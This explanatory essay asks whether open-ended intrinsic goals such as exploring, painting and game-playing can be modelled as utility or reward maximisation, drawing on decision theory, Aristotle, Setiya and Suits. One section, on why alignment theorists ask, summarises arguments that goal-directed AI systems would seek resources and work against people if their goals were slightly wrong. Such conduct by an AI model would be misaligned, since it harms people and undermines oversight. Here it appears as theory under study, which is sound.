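# Open-ended intrinsic goals (exploration, learning and creative work) and whether they can be modelled as optimisation

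## The question, and what it means to model a goal as optimisation

An open-ended intrinsic goal is one that a person values for its own sake and that has no point at which it is complete. Most familiar examples involve exploration, learning or creative work. Decision theory and machine learning usually represent a goal as a quantity to maximise, but it is unclear how well this suits open-ended intrinsic goals.

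A ship on a voyage of discovery sails along a coast that nobody aboard has seen. The crew land where something looks interesting, collect plants, and change course when they come to a river mouth. The voyage ends when the ship comes home, but turning back on the first morning to get home sooner would not make it a better voyage. A faster passage is better for a freighter carrying grain between two harbours, because its owner wants the grain delivered and gains from every day saved.

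Or take a woman who paints for its own sake. Her neighbour, who is painting a fence, does better with every tin of paint he saves, as long as the fence comes out the same. She could also use less paint, or none if she left the canvas bare, but for her thinner paint is just a different way of painting, which she may or may not like.

Efficiency means getting the same result with less time, effort or material. The word clearly applies to delivering grain or painting a fence, where using less of these leaves the result unchanged. For the explorer and the painter, however, the days at sea and the paint on the canvas are part of what they wanted in the first place. They still value some kinds of efficiency. The explorer welcomes a faster ship if it lets her see more coast before the food runs out, and the painter welcomes cheaper paint. But making supplies last is an instrumental goal, pursued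 because it helps to achieve something else.

"Intrinsic" and "open-ended" are separate properties. Wanting to stand at the South Pole once, purely for its own sake, is an intrinsic goal but not an open-ended one. Staying solvent is open-ended because it has no finishing point, but most people want it for the sake of other things. The puzzling goals have both properties, and the activities that serve them are often what philosophers call atelic, meaning that they do not aim at their own completion. Strolling is atelic, while building a house is not.

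Open-ended pursuits contain many goals that can be completed. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes a reader who races through a novel, then goes straight back to the bookshop for a different one, because she knows how the first ends. Each question the plot raises, such as whether the butler did it, closes once she has the answer. Ady and colleagues note that she could also get the answer by asking someone who has read the book. That would be efficient if she wanted only the answer, but it is of little use if she wants to read.

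### The basic terms

Jan Leike and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation from its environment. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and the policy is the rule that links a history to the next action, or to a set of probabilities over next actions. The painter's history is every look at the canvas and every stroke she has made, and her policy is whatever connects that history to her next stroke.

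A utility function gives each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a captain assigns 10 to finding a passage through a strait, 0 to finding it blocked by ice, and 4 to carrying on along the open coast. If the strait has an even chance of being clear, entering it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she goes in. If the chance is three in ten, the expected utility is 3, so she stays on the coast.

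The word "outcome" can mean two things, and the choice between them matters a great deal for open-ended goals. It can mean the final state, such as the charts in the captain's cabin on the day of her return, or the whole history, including how she got them.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. A reward function gives the agent a number at every step, and the agent's task is to choose actions that make these numbers large over time. Leike and colleagues mention that the rewards can be combined by averaging them or by exponential discounting, which shrinks later rewards by a constant factor per step.

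### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that optimisation can model a goal may be about how an observer describes the agent, what the agent prefers, or how the agent decides. Much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings.

The as-if claim, that an observer can describe the behaviour as maximising something, is almost always true, but only trivially. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), gives a recipe that works for any policy. Let U(h, a) equal 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The actual policy then scores 1 at every step and every other policy scores less, so the agent is a perfect maximiser of U. For the painter, U assigns 1 to whichever stroke she was going to make anyway, so it only restates her policy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply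 about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that, for any recorded history of behaviour, some utility function ranks that history above all others.

Leike and colleagues had used a similar recipe to prove that a suitable reward function exists. They defined H as the set of histories in which an AI system behaves acceptably, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belonged to H. The best policy under that reward stays inside H. If each step were scored separately, an agent might earn more in total by taking one out-of-character action that prolonged its run, and tying the reward to the whole history prevents this. The result is weak because it shows only that such a function exists. Among the questions they left open are whether a learned reward model could represent the function and whether it could learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

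Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give examples that show how easily a system can fit a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". A rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that gives zero to everything is consistent with every system, since nothing the system does could earn more. To rule out such readings, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple reward functions or for descriptions that help with prediction. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a goal is always relative to the choice of such a principle. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise allows many different readings of one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by behaviour, even in principle.

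Usefulness for prediction is the most developed of these principles. MacDermott (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, takes it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and turns it into a numerical measure. Behaviour is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that it can be predicted by assuming the system is optimising that function. Random behaviour scores lowest and uniquely optimal behaviour highest. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, defends the maximiser model similarly. It accepts that his argument is technically sound, but argues that where the model is worth using, the behaviour will also look goal-directed.

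That is a fair answer, and the question about the painter becomes whether any compact utility function predicts what she does better than a description of her habits. This is especially hard to judge for explorers. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take MacDermott's example of a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid, and remove the cheese. All routes are then equally good, so nobody can tell a mouse pursuing cheese from one wandering at random. An observer who insists on naming a destination for the ship has a similar problem. The ship's course looks aimless if the goal is taken to be "reach the cape", however well the crew is exploring.

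The preference claim, that a utility or reward function fits what the agent prefers, is more demanding because the function must also correctly predict choices the agent has not yet faced. Suppose the painter is offered a machine that would immediately produce a canvas identical to the one she would have finished by spring. If a utility function over finished canvases captured her preferences, she would accept or be indifferent. Someone who paints for the sake of painting has reason to refuse. Her refusal would rule out that function, but it would leave open whether another function, defined over whole histories, fits her preferences. It would also leave open the reward hypothesis, the conjecture that a reward signal can express any goal. The preference claim also requires some consistency. If she prefers drawing to oils and oils to printmaking, she must prefer drawing to printmaking.

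The search claim is about how the agent decides: it goes through options and picks the one that scores best. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski quotes a widely used definition from the literature on learned optimisation, which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser under this definition because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

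Behaviour alone may not show whether a system is searching. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs for noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules each time, and the other looks its move up in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. A program can also search without having a goal in the ordinary sense. For example, it could search through its available actions for one whose name begins with "A".

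The painter has thirty years of practice. She looks at the canvas, reaches for the ochre and paints a stroke beside the last one. She never lays out the possible strokes and scores them, so the search claim is false of her. The as-if claim is still true, because Shah's recipe describes her as a perfect maximiser anyway. Whether the preference claim is true depends on how she would answer offers like the one about the machine, and we can't infer her answers from the recipe or from her lack of searching.

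The claim that a real painter is searching can be true at one hour and false at the next. On some mornings she makes four small sketches and picks the best, which is a short search. When she mixes a grey, compares it with the grey on the canvas and adds a touch of blue, she resembles a thermostat correcting a temperature. Demski classes thermostats as control processes, which the definition he quotes does not cover. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* makes a related distinction between computing the best answer on the spot and applying a function learned earlier. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum and places humans somewhere in between.

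Researchers disagree about which of these facts counts as having a goal. Daniel Filan, reviewing his own post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, says he still regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that either behaviour or internal states can yield an objective measure of goal-directedness. The dispute matters less for the painter than it might seem, because there is a fact about whether her brain runs a search, even if the answer to whether she has a goal depends on who is describing her.

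### Maximising is not economising

Optimisation is different from efficiency. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimisation problem as an objective function to maximise or minimise and a feasible region, the set of options to search. Neither part has to include time or cost, though someone can subtract cost in the objective or use it to limit the region. So the opening examples, in which doing something faster or more cheaply does not mean doing it better, don't show that these activities can't be modelled as optimisation.

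Rajcic and Søgaard distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a given number of minutes. A player can pursue the first single-mindedly and be happy to stay on court all afternoon. Some objectives even reward slowness. An explorer maximising the number of new bays seen would prolong the voyage, and a painter maximising hours spent painting would keep painting.

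Exponential discounting complicates this a little by giving an agent with a single reward to collect a reason to hurry, even if the person who set the task had none. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. But discounting gives an agent no reason to stop early if it is rewarded at every step. Discounted at the same rate, a reward of 1 per step adds up to about 6.5 over ten steps and to 10 if the rewards never stop, so the agent prefers to continue.

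The tempting argument still leaves a harder question about which quantity a painter would be maximising. "Hours spent painting" avoids the absurdity of the bare canvas, but a painter who never slept would score higher on it, and few painters would want to live that way. The number of canvases has the same defect, and so does novelty if any random smear counts as new. Someone who says that optimisation can model the painter's goal, in the sense of the preference claim, has to say what she wants more of.

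### Why alignment theorists ask

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and several of its best-known arguments for danger assume that a system will pursue its final goals efficiently and without limit. One, as Shah states it, is that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* presents another, that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as matter and energy. Its examples include a maximiser of paperclips, a maximiser of diamonds and a system that only wants a button kept pressed for as long as possible. The as-if claim cannot support these arguments, because it is equally true of rocks. Supporting them requires a claim about what the system prefers or how it chooses. Shah therefore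 proposes, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, that researchers consider designs other than long-term optimisation of a single goal, and *Will AI be able to rethink its goals?* raises the possibility of an AI system with a purpose that nobody could frame as an optimisation problem. Arbital presents instrumental convergence as true of most goals by default, and allows for special cases. Whether a love of exploring or painting would be a special case depends on what such a goal is and whether more resources would serve it.

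## Activities whose end is the doing itself

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes two kinds of doing. A *kinesis*, usually translated as "movement" or "process", is for the sake of a result and stays incomplete until the result is there, as building a house does until the house is built. An *energeia*, an "activity" or "actuality", contains its own end, so it is complete at every moment. Seeing is an example, because someone looking at a mountain has already seen it.

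Aristotle counts an activity as an energeia if "she is doing it" already implies "she has done it". Seeing, understanding, thinking, living well and being happy meet this test, while building, learning and slimming do not. He adds that slimming has to stop at some point, but living well does not.

In book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts building a temple with seeing and pleasure. Building has stages, such as fitting the stones together and fluting a column, which differ from each other and from making the temple as a whole. It is complete only at its last moment, or over the whole time it takes. Seeing has no such stages, and neither does pleasure, because a pleasure does not have to last longer to be complete.

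"Faster" is the wrong word for some activities, such as seeing, because they have no end point to reach sooner, as building a temple does. Seeing can still be better or worse, and Aristotle thinks it is best when a healthy eye looks at the finest thing it can see. So an energeia, an activity whose end is the doing itself, can be better or worse at any moment without being nearer to completion or further from it, and someone who wants to model it as optimisation still has something to improve.

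Scholars disagree about the passage in the *Metaphysics*. Myles Burnyeat argues in *Kinēsis vs. energeia* that it does not fit the overall plan of the book in which it appears. This matters for reading Aristotle, but the distinction does not depend on the passage, since he makes much the same distinction with the temple example.

Learning and walking are more awkward entries on the list of incomplete processes, since people often do both for their own sake. Whether an activity is complete seems to depend on how one describes it. Someone learning the French word for "spoon" has not yet learned it, but someone who is studying French has already studied French. Similarly, a painter working on her sister's portrait has already painted, but she has not yet painted the portrait.

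### Telic and atelic

Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, borrows the terms "telic" and "atelic" from linguistics for a distinction close to Aristotle's. A telic activity, such as walking home, has a point at which it is finished. People can stop an atelic activity, such as going for a walk, but they can't finish it. Setiya reads Aristotle's "walking" as walking from one place to another, which removes the apparent conflict between their accounts. He counts even an endless activity, such as listing all the prime numbers, as telic if it aims at completion.

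He uses the distinction to explain a kind of midlife crisis. A scientist solves a problem she cares about, moves to the next one and solves that too. Each success removes the goal that gave her work its purpose, which he compares to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". Living forever would not help, because it would only give her more problems to get through. He advises her to reverse the order of her reasons and solve the problem in order to do science, just as a philosopher might write an essay on Aristotle in order to study Aristotle.

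Setiya remarks that people count their telic achievements, such as books and students. An atelic activity has no such achievements to count, although one can measure how long it lasts. In a note to *Diachronic agency*, Ferrero (2022) considers someone who tries to make an atelic activity last as long as possible. He thinks she has added a second, telic goal of maximising its length. If she is out walking and goes home at noon, she has failed at the second goal, but her walk was still a good one. A painter who maximises hours at the easel has likewise added a goal that other painters don't have. Ferrero suggests that living may be an exception. It may aim at its own continuation, so that ending it is a failure even for someone who never set out to live as long as possible.

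Most real pursuits are both telic and atelic, which is the main difficulty with the distinction. Setiya admits that nobody can simply do philosophy. A person has to read a book, work through a problem or write a paper, and all of these finish. Ferrero points out that most of Setiya's examples have telic parts, and compares them to a *perpetuum mobile*, a piece of music that could go on indefinitely. Each phrase has to resolve properly, and the resolution leads the player into the next. He also mentions people who make art for the sake of the process and may never finish the piece. The intended piece still matters to them because it determines what counts as working on it.

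In *Against Seizing the Day*, Kauppinen thinks this dependence undermines Setiya's advice. Suppose a philosopher is working on a puzzle about knowledge. To philosophise for its own sake, she has to take the puzzle seriously, but Setiya's advice seems to imply that solving it is futile. Kauppinen doubts that a rational person can hold both attitudes. He also argues that without a reason to pursue a telic project, there is no reason to engage in the atelic activity that is an aspect of it. His example is an accountant who does difficult mathematics in order to swindle pensioners. Once she starts to doubt the meaning of her life, telling her to enjoy the mathematics is little comfort.

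Setiya has a partial defence, since he says that telic ends can be valuable in themselves and warns only against letting them dominate a life. The example of the accountant is also biased, because her aim is harmful, and harm could spoil the activity even if triviality would not. A completed crossword, for example, is of no use to anyone, but many people have good reason to spend an hour on one.

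Kauppinen proposes a middle category of activities, which he calls weakly atelic. Parenting and governing a country have no finishing point, but they have an aim beyond the activity itself, such as good government, which exists only while people keep working at it. His view is close to that of the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who looked for the point of such activities in shared practices with their own standards.

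### Games and the inefficient route

Games are a good test of whether a trivial aim makes an activity pointless, because many have aims as trivial as getting a small ball into a hole. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, defines playing a game by four elements. The player tries to bring about a specific state of affairs and uses only means that the rules permit. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the player accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible. His shorter, less exact version is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

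In golf, Suits calls the ball being in the hole the pre-lusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, a game) because anyone can describe it without mentioning golf. The quickest way to achieve it is to carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The rules require the golfer to use a club instead, and he accepts this because he couldn't otherwise play golf. According to the New Statesman (2019), golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride. The climber's pre-lusory goal is to be at the summit, and her rule is to get there by climbing. She can follow that rule even if nobody has written it down.

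People usually reject an efficient method because it has some other drawback. Suits gives the example of cutting off your head, which would cure a toothache but also kill you. Runners in a race could safely take a shortcut across the infield, and they avoid it only because the rules forbid it. In an office, a rule alone would be a very bad reason to reject an efficient method.

Suits makes the point with a conversation between Smith and Jones, who are both travelling from A to C. Smith wants to hear a concert at C, and the best route is through B. When he learns of a rule against going through B, he starts a petition to abolish it. Jones won't sign, because he has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get from A to C without going through B, and before Robinson does, so the rule is part of his goal.

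In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka stresses that players follow such rules willingly. He thinks a game is valuable partly because it is difficult and partly because players choose it for its difficulty. Since the goal itself is trivial, all the value lies in the process.

Players still care about efficiency. Suits separates constitutive rules, which make a game the game it is, from rules of skill, such as "keep your eye on the ball". Someone who breaks a rule of skill is playing badly, but someone who breaks a constitutive rule is no longer playing. In optimisation terms, constitutive rules shrink the feasible region, the set of options the player may search. Without such rules, the minimum number of strokes on a golf hole would be zero, because the player could put the ball in by hand. A good amateur who follows the rules might need four, and may practise for years to take four strokes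 on holes that now take him five.

When a golfer agrees to play, he gives up the most efficient ways of getting the ball into the hole, and then tries to be as efficient as he can within the rules. Describing him as minimising strokes predicts his play on the green well, but it fails badly at predicting how he spends his Saturday, because a golfer who wanted few strokes above all else would stay at home and take none.

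### Trying to win without needing the win

Suits noticed that a runner asked about her purpose can accurately say that she wants to cross the line ahead of the others, to win, or to take part in the race. Crossing the line first is not enough to win, since she might have cut across the infield. She can also take part and still come last. Suits treats taking part as an ordinary goal in life, like wealth or glory, rather than a goal within the game.

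The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of game player. An achievement player tries to win because she values winning. A striving player temporarily takes up the aim of winning because she wants the struggle. Nguyen argues that what he calls stupid games show that striving play must exist. In Twister, for example, players put hands and feet on coloured spots until someone falls over. Falling over is the best part, but it's funny only if the players were really trying to stay up, so they have to pursue a goal that differs from their reason for playing.

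Someone who plays to win and someone who plays for the struggle may look the same during a match, because both run for every ball. Suppose two evenly matched friends play tennis every week, and someone offers one of them secret coaching that would let her win every time. She has a reason to accept if she plays to win, but a reason to refuse if she plays for the struggle, because the coaching would end the close matches. A utility function that counted only wins would predict her shots in either case, but it might wrongly predict that she would accept the coaching.

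Striving play also partly answers Kauppinen's worry about holding two attitudes at once. Millions of people take a card game seriously for an evening and don't care the next morning who won, and this doesn't seem incoherent. It is less clear that this works for science or philosophy. Other people may rely on a scientist's result, so she has reason to care whether it is right even after she stops enjoying the problem.

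Someone who plays for the sake of playing can still go to extremes. Suits imagines a racing driver called Mario who runs over a child because leaving the track would disqualify him. Suits argues that Mario is still playing a game, though it is natural to object that someone who will do anything to win has stopped playing one. Mario has kept to the rules, which limit how he may get to the finishing line but not what he may do to stay in the race. He has done a terrible thing because racing is the overriding concern of his life.

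Games are an imperfect model for the painter and the explorer in another way, because Suits requires the player to aim at a specific state of affairs that can be described in advance. A climber can point to the summit before she starts, but a painter with a bare canvas often has nothing comparable to point to. Ferrero borrows the philosopher Talbot Brewer's term "dialectical" for activities, such as friendship, whose point people keep working out as they go. Suits's definition explains why someone would prefer a harder way of reaching a known goal, but it doesn't cover someone who has no such goal in mind.

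### Difficulty as part of what people want

In the 2008 essay "High Challenge", Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, argues for valuing difficulty. He starts from the prediction that machines will one day do all the work and people will play computer games instead. The games will contain difficult tasks, so someone will write programs to help the players. One programmer will then be removing the difficulty that another put in. If players want only gold and experience points, making the game easy from the start would be simpler. He follows this reasoning until people are staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN".

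Since almost nobody wants that, Yudkowsky concludes that some goals must be good to pursue, not just to satisfy. In a race, it matters that the runner has real competitors, could lose, and uses her own skill and willpower instead of pressing a button. He calls this valuing a "4D" state, with time as the fourth dimension, which amounts to valuing a history. One reader objected that memories are physical, so a final state that includes memories of the race already contains everything of value. That objection works only if false memories of a race are as good as true ones, which Yudkowsky would deny because he insists on true effort and a true victory.

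The essay relies on readers sharing the writer's preferences, and he doesn't claim that every goal is like a race. If someone had worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years and an alien then offered her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs any fun she would have had in finding the cure herself. Aristotle made a similar point about war in a passage Setiya quotes, saying that anyone who turned friends into enemies to have battles would seem murderous. Setiya adds that it would be insane to foster injustice to have something to reform.

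The alien's offer, like the machine that would give the painter her finished canvas at once, provides the result without the work. The cancer researcher should accept, even if she loved the research, and then look for another problem, while the climber turns down the helicopter. Many people would hesitate because they want both the result and the work. A model of their preferences would have to include how much of one they would trade for the other.

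### Ends that people miss by aiming at them

People tend to miss some ends of this kind when they aim directly at them. John Stuart Mill, in a passage Setiya quotes, concluded after a breakdown at the age of 20 that happiness comes only to people whose minds are on something else, such as the happiness of others or an art they pursue for its own sake. Setiya finds this a bizarre diagnosis of Mill's own case, because Mill was already devoted to reforming the world when he broke down. His case shows that focusing on something else is not sufficient for happiness, but Mill claimed only that it is necessary, which his case doesn't refute.

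The obstacle to getting such an end just by deciding to have it might be a fact about human minds or part of the end itself. One way to tell is to ask whether a person with perfect control over her attention and moods would still face it. By this test, the obstacle to absorption seems psychological. An ordinary climber who keeps checking whether she is absorbed stops thinking about the rock, but a climber with perfect control could keep all her attention on it. Ordinary people manage something similar indirectly, for example by choosing a route hard enough to occupy them fully.

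To dance spontaneously is to dance without having planned to, so by definition nobody can carry out a plan to dance spontaneously at nine o'clock, however well they control their moods. A person can still make spontaneous dancing more likely by keeping Saturday evening free and going somewhere with a band.

A striving player faces a structural obstacle too, because nobody can struggle without something to struggle for. She overcomes it by adopting the aim of winning, which is why Twister players have to try to stay up.

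Whether the difficulty Mill described is psychological or structural depends on what happiness is. If happiness is a pleasant feeling, the difficulty is psychological, and a good enough drug would remove it. Aristotle thought that pleasure does not arise without activity, and that it completes an activity as an accompanying end, like the bloom on people in the prime of youth. If happiness consists of pleasures like this, the difficulty is structural. The pleasure of working out a proof would then depend on working one out, and a drug could at best produce a different pleasure.

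Neither kind of obstacle rules out a utility function for these ends. The dancer can prefer evenings with spontaneous dancing to evenings without it, and choose between Saturdays on that basis. The structural obstacle only prevents her from pursuing spontaneity by scoring each step for how much it would add and taking the best one. She could still use the score earlier in the week to decide which evenings to leave free, as long as she stops using it before the dancing starts.

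## Utility functions over whole courses of events

A painter who turns down the machine-made canvas might still have a utility function over histories, one that counts the months of painting as part of the outcome. Decision theory allows such a function because its central result, a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, restricts how people rank outcomes but not what counts as an outcome.

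### The theorem and its axioms

The theorem is about preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes a probability, and a sure thing is a gamble with only one outcome. Demski sets out the theorem's four axioms, which are conditions on the agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
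- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, replacing A with B inside a larger gamble never makes that gamble worse for her, and the reverse also holds.

If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function over outcomes such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

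Suppose the painter would rather spend next year drawing than working in oils, and would rather work in oils than make prints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes how to put numbers on such a ranking, using an idea from Frank Ramsey that von Neumann and Morgenstern later adopted. If printmaking gets 0 and drawing gets 1, we can find the number for oils by offering her a choice between oils for certain and a gamble between the other two. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a three-in-four chance of drawing, oils gets 0.75. The end points are arbitrary. If printmaking got 1 and drawing got 5, oils would get 4 and she would make the same choices.

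Those three numbers determine how she should choose between any other gambles over the same three activities. She should prefer oils to an even chance of drawing or printmaking, because 0.5 is less than 0.75, but she should give up oils for a nine-in-ten chance of drawing. If she doesn't, either the numbers are wrong or her preferences break one of the axioms.

### What counts as an outcome

*VNM Theorem*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, starts with "some set of outcomes" and builds gambles out of them. The axioms don't specify whether an outcome is an end state, such as a ship being in port, or also includes everything that happened on the way there. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice covers everything relevant to the agent. The theory therefore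 offers no grounds for criticising the description.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case for including the process. He argues that people's preferences can depend on how a choice comes about, including who makes it. He calls the end result the "culmination outcome" and the result together with the process the "comprehensive outcome". His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself. She would sit in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcomes differ.

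Describing outcomes without the process that led to them can make sensible people look inconsistent. Suppose the guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one. If the only outcomes are "apple" and "nothing", her preference seems to reverse when someone removes an apple she wasn't going to eat. Her choices are consistent once the description distinguishes taking the last apple, which she avoids out of politeness, from taking one of two.

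Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) extends the formal theory of choice to agents who value processes as well as results. In general, such an agent's choices remain consistent if the description of each option includes every feature of the process that she cares about, and if her ranking of options described this way doesn't depend on which other options are available. The polite guest meets both conditions, although her ranking of end states alone does depend on the other options.

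Exploration poses a further problem for the independence axiom. Imagine an explorer who is indifferent between visiting a coast that she knows has cliffs and one that she knows has dunes. She would rather sail to an unmapped coast with an even chance of either, because she would discover which it has. This preference violates independence, which implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both. The obvious repair is to treat discovering cliffs as a different outcome from visiting cliffs she already knew about. But nobody can offer her the discovery of cliffs as a sure thing, because if she were sure of the cliffs, she couldn't discover them. Completeness still requires her to rank that impossible offer against all the others. She could perhaps do so in imagination, but none of her choices would show whether she had ranked it correctly.

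### Two voyages to the same port

Suppose two voyages end in the same port. The short one takes 4 days and makes 2 landfalls, and the long one takes 20 days and makes 9. Three captains value them differently. Alba cares only about reaching port, which is worth 10 to her. Bruno also gives 10 for reaching port, but subtracts 0.2 for each day at sea. Clara gives 10 for reaching port, doesn't mind the days, and adds 1 for each landfall.

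| Captain | Utility | Short voyage | Long voyage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | 10 for reaching port | 10 | 10 |
| Bruno | 10 for reaching port, minus 0.2 per day | 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Clara | 10 for reaching port, plus 1 per landfall | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 9 = 19 |

Alba is indifferent, Bruno takes the short voyage and Clara takes the long one. If someone could put the ship in port instantly, Bruno would like that best and Clara least. Yet all three can maximise expected utility, and the axioms give no reason to call Clara less rational than Bruno.

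Some philosophers define utility maximisation in a way that favours Bruno. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper defines it as minimising the ratio of resources spent to ends achieved, with the ends weighted by importance. Clara's ratio is hard to determine, because her days at sea use up resources and also give her what she wants. Piper herself points out that some actions are not means to anything further, as when someone raises her arm just to raise it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't involve resources, so they can accommodate both Clara's case and the raised arm.

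Clara still has reason to be careful with food. Suppose the ship's store holds 60 daily rations, enough for three long voyages and 27 landfalls. If the crew eat three-quarters of a ration each day, a long voyage uses 15 rations instead of 20, and the same store lasts for four voyages and 36 landfalls. Clara will impose short rations if the season is long enough for a fourth voyage. If winter allows only one voyage, the saved food is no use to her and the crew can eat full rations.

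The 60 rations would also cover fifteen short voyages with 30 landfalls in total, more than the 27 from three long ones at full rations. If all the landfalls are new, Clara's utility function favours fifteen trips in waters close to home. Many explorers would find this absurd, since they want to get a long way from anywhere they know. Their utility functions would have to count something besides landfalls, such as distance from charted waters, which the theory also permits. But whenever a function adds up separate items, it gives the agent a reason to get each one using as little as possible of whatever is scarce. Efficiency can therefore matter again, even to someone who doesn't mind how long a voyage takes.

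With unlimited food, by contrast, Clara has no best voyage, because any voyage that ends could have included one more landfall. She would even give up reaching port for eleven more landfalls, since port is worth only 10.

Suppose instead that each landfall is worth 80 per cent as much to her as the one before. However many she makes, their total value stays below 5, so she would never give up port for them. But she would still keep putting off her return, because the next landfall always adds a little. She would turn home only if landfalls added nothing after some point, or if she wanted something else more.

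If she shares Bruno's dislike of days at sea and each landfall takes two days, each voyage to a new landfall lowers her utility by 0.4. The fifth landfall is worth 0.41 and the sixth only 0.33, so she turns back after the fifth. The loss might represent missing her friends. In Setiya's terms, she has stopped exploring without finishing it. This model also needs a history, because the value of the next landfall depends on how many came before. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, could express this only if the observation included a running count of landfalls.

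### Settling for good enough

Another way to stop Clara from sailing for ever is to drop maximising. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that is good enough. Suppose a fourth captain, Dora, values voyages as Clara originally did, with 1 for every landfall, but accepts any voyage worth at least 15. She refuses the short voyage, at 12, and accepts the long one, at 19, without asking whether a longer one would be better. Her rule doesn't push her towards extremes, but she may still accept a voyage of a thousand days if it is the first she is offered.

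Someone could describe Dora as maximising a function that gives 1 to any voyage worth at least 15 and 0 to the rest. That description fits the choices above, but it fails once there is risk. A maximiser of this function would seek the highest possible chance of a good enough voyage, so it would add spare sails, then a second ship, to raise the chance from 99 per cent to 99.9. If Dora treats plans as she treats voyages, she settles for a plan that is good enough and sets off.

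Satisficing suits some open-ended pursuits better than others. Dora's voyage meets her threshold at the fifth landfall, and a sixth makes no difference to whether she accepts it. This gives the voyage a finishing point, which a love of exploring is supposed to lack. The painter may well work until the morning has gone well enough and then stop. But to explain why she returns each day, a satisficing model needs a new threshold every morning and has to take for granted that she wants to meet it.

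### Whether any behaviour would fit

Including the process makes the theory flexible enough for Clara, but it may also make the theory empty, since Shah's recipe fits a utility function over histories to any behaviour. Shah explains why the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't prevent this. Most of its axioms concern probabilities, so in a world without chance they require little more than transitive preferences. An observer can always construct such preferences by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

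The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose someone likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays to get A back. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, she now has what she started with, less the money. But if whole histories can be outcomes, she may prefer to pay to go round in a circle. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which sets out this objection before arguing against it, compares the money pump to a trip to Paris and back. The traveller comes home poorer, and the airline could claim to have pumped her for money, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

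In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) argues that for this reason behaviour alone can never reveal intransitive preferences. Suppose the painter chooses oils over printmaking on Monday, printmaking over drawing on Tuesday, and drawing over oils on Wednesday. These choices look circular, but she could say that drawing on a Wednesday differs from drawing on a Tuesday. Dreier proposes asking her whether she had that difference in mind. If she didn't, her preferences are inconsistent.

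The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule, under which two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This gives sensible results for the painter. She has good reason to prefer painting a picture to receiving an identical one from a machine, so those outcomes differ. Drawing on a Tuesday and drawing on a Wednesday count as the same outcome, unless the light is better on one of those days. But the rule requires someone to judge which preferences are rational, and many decision theorists hoped to leave that to the agent.

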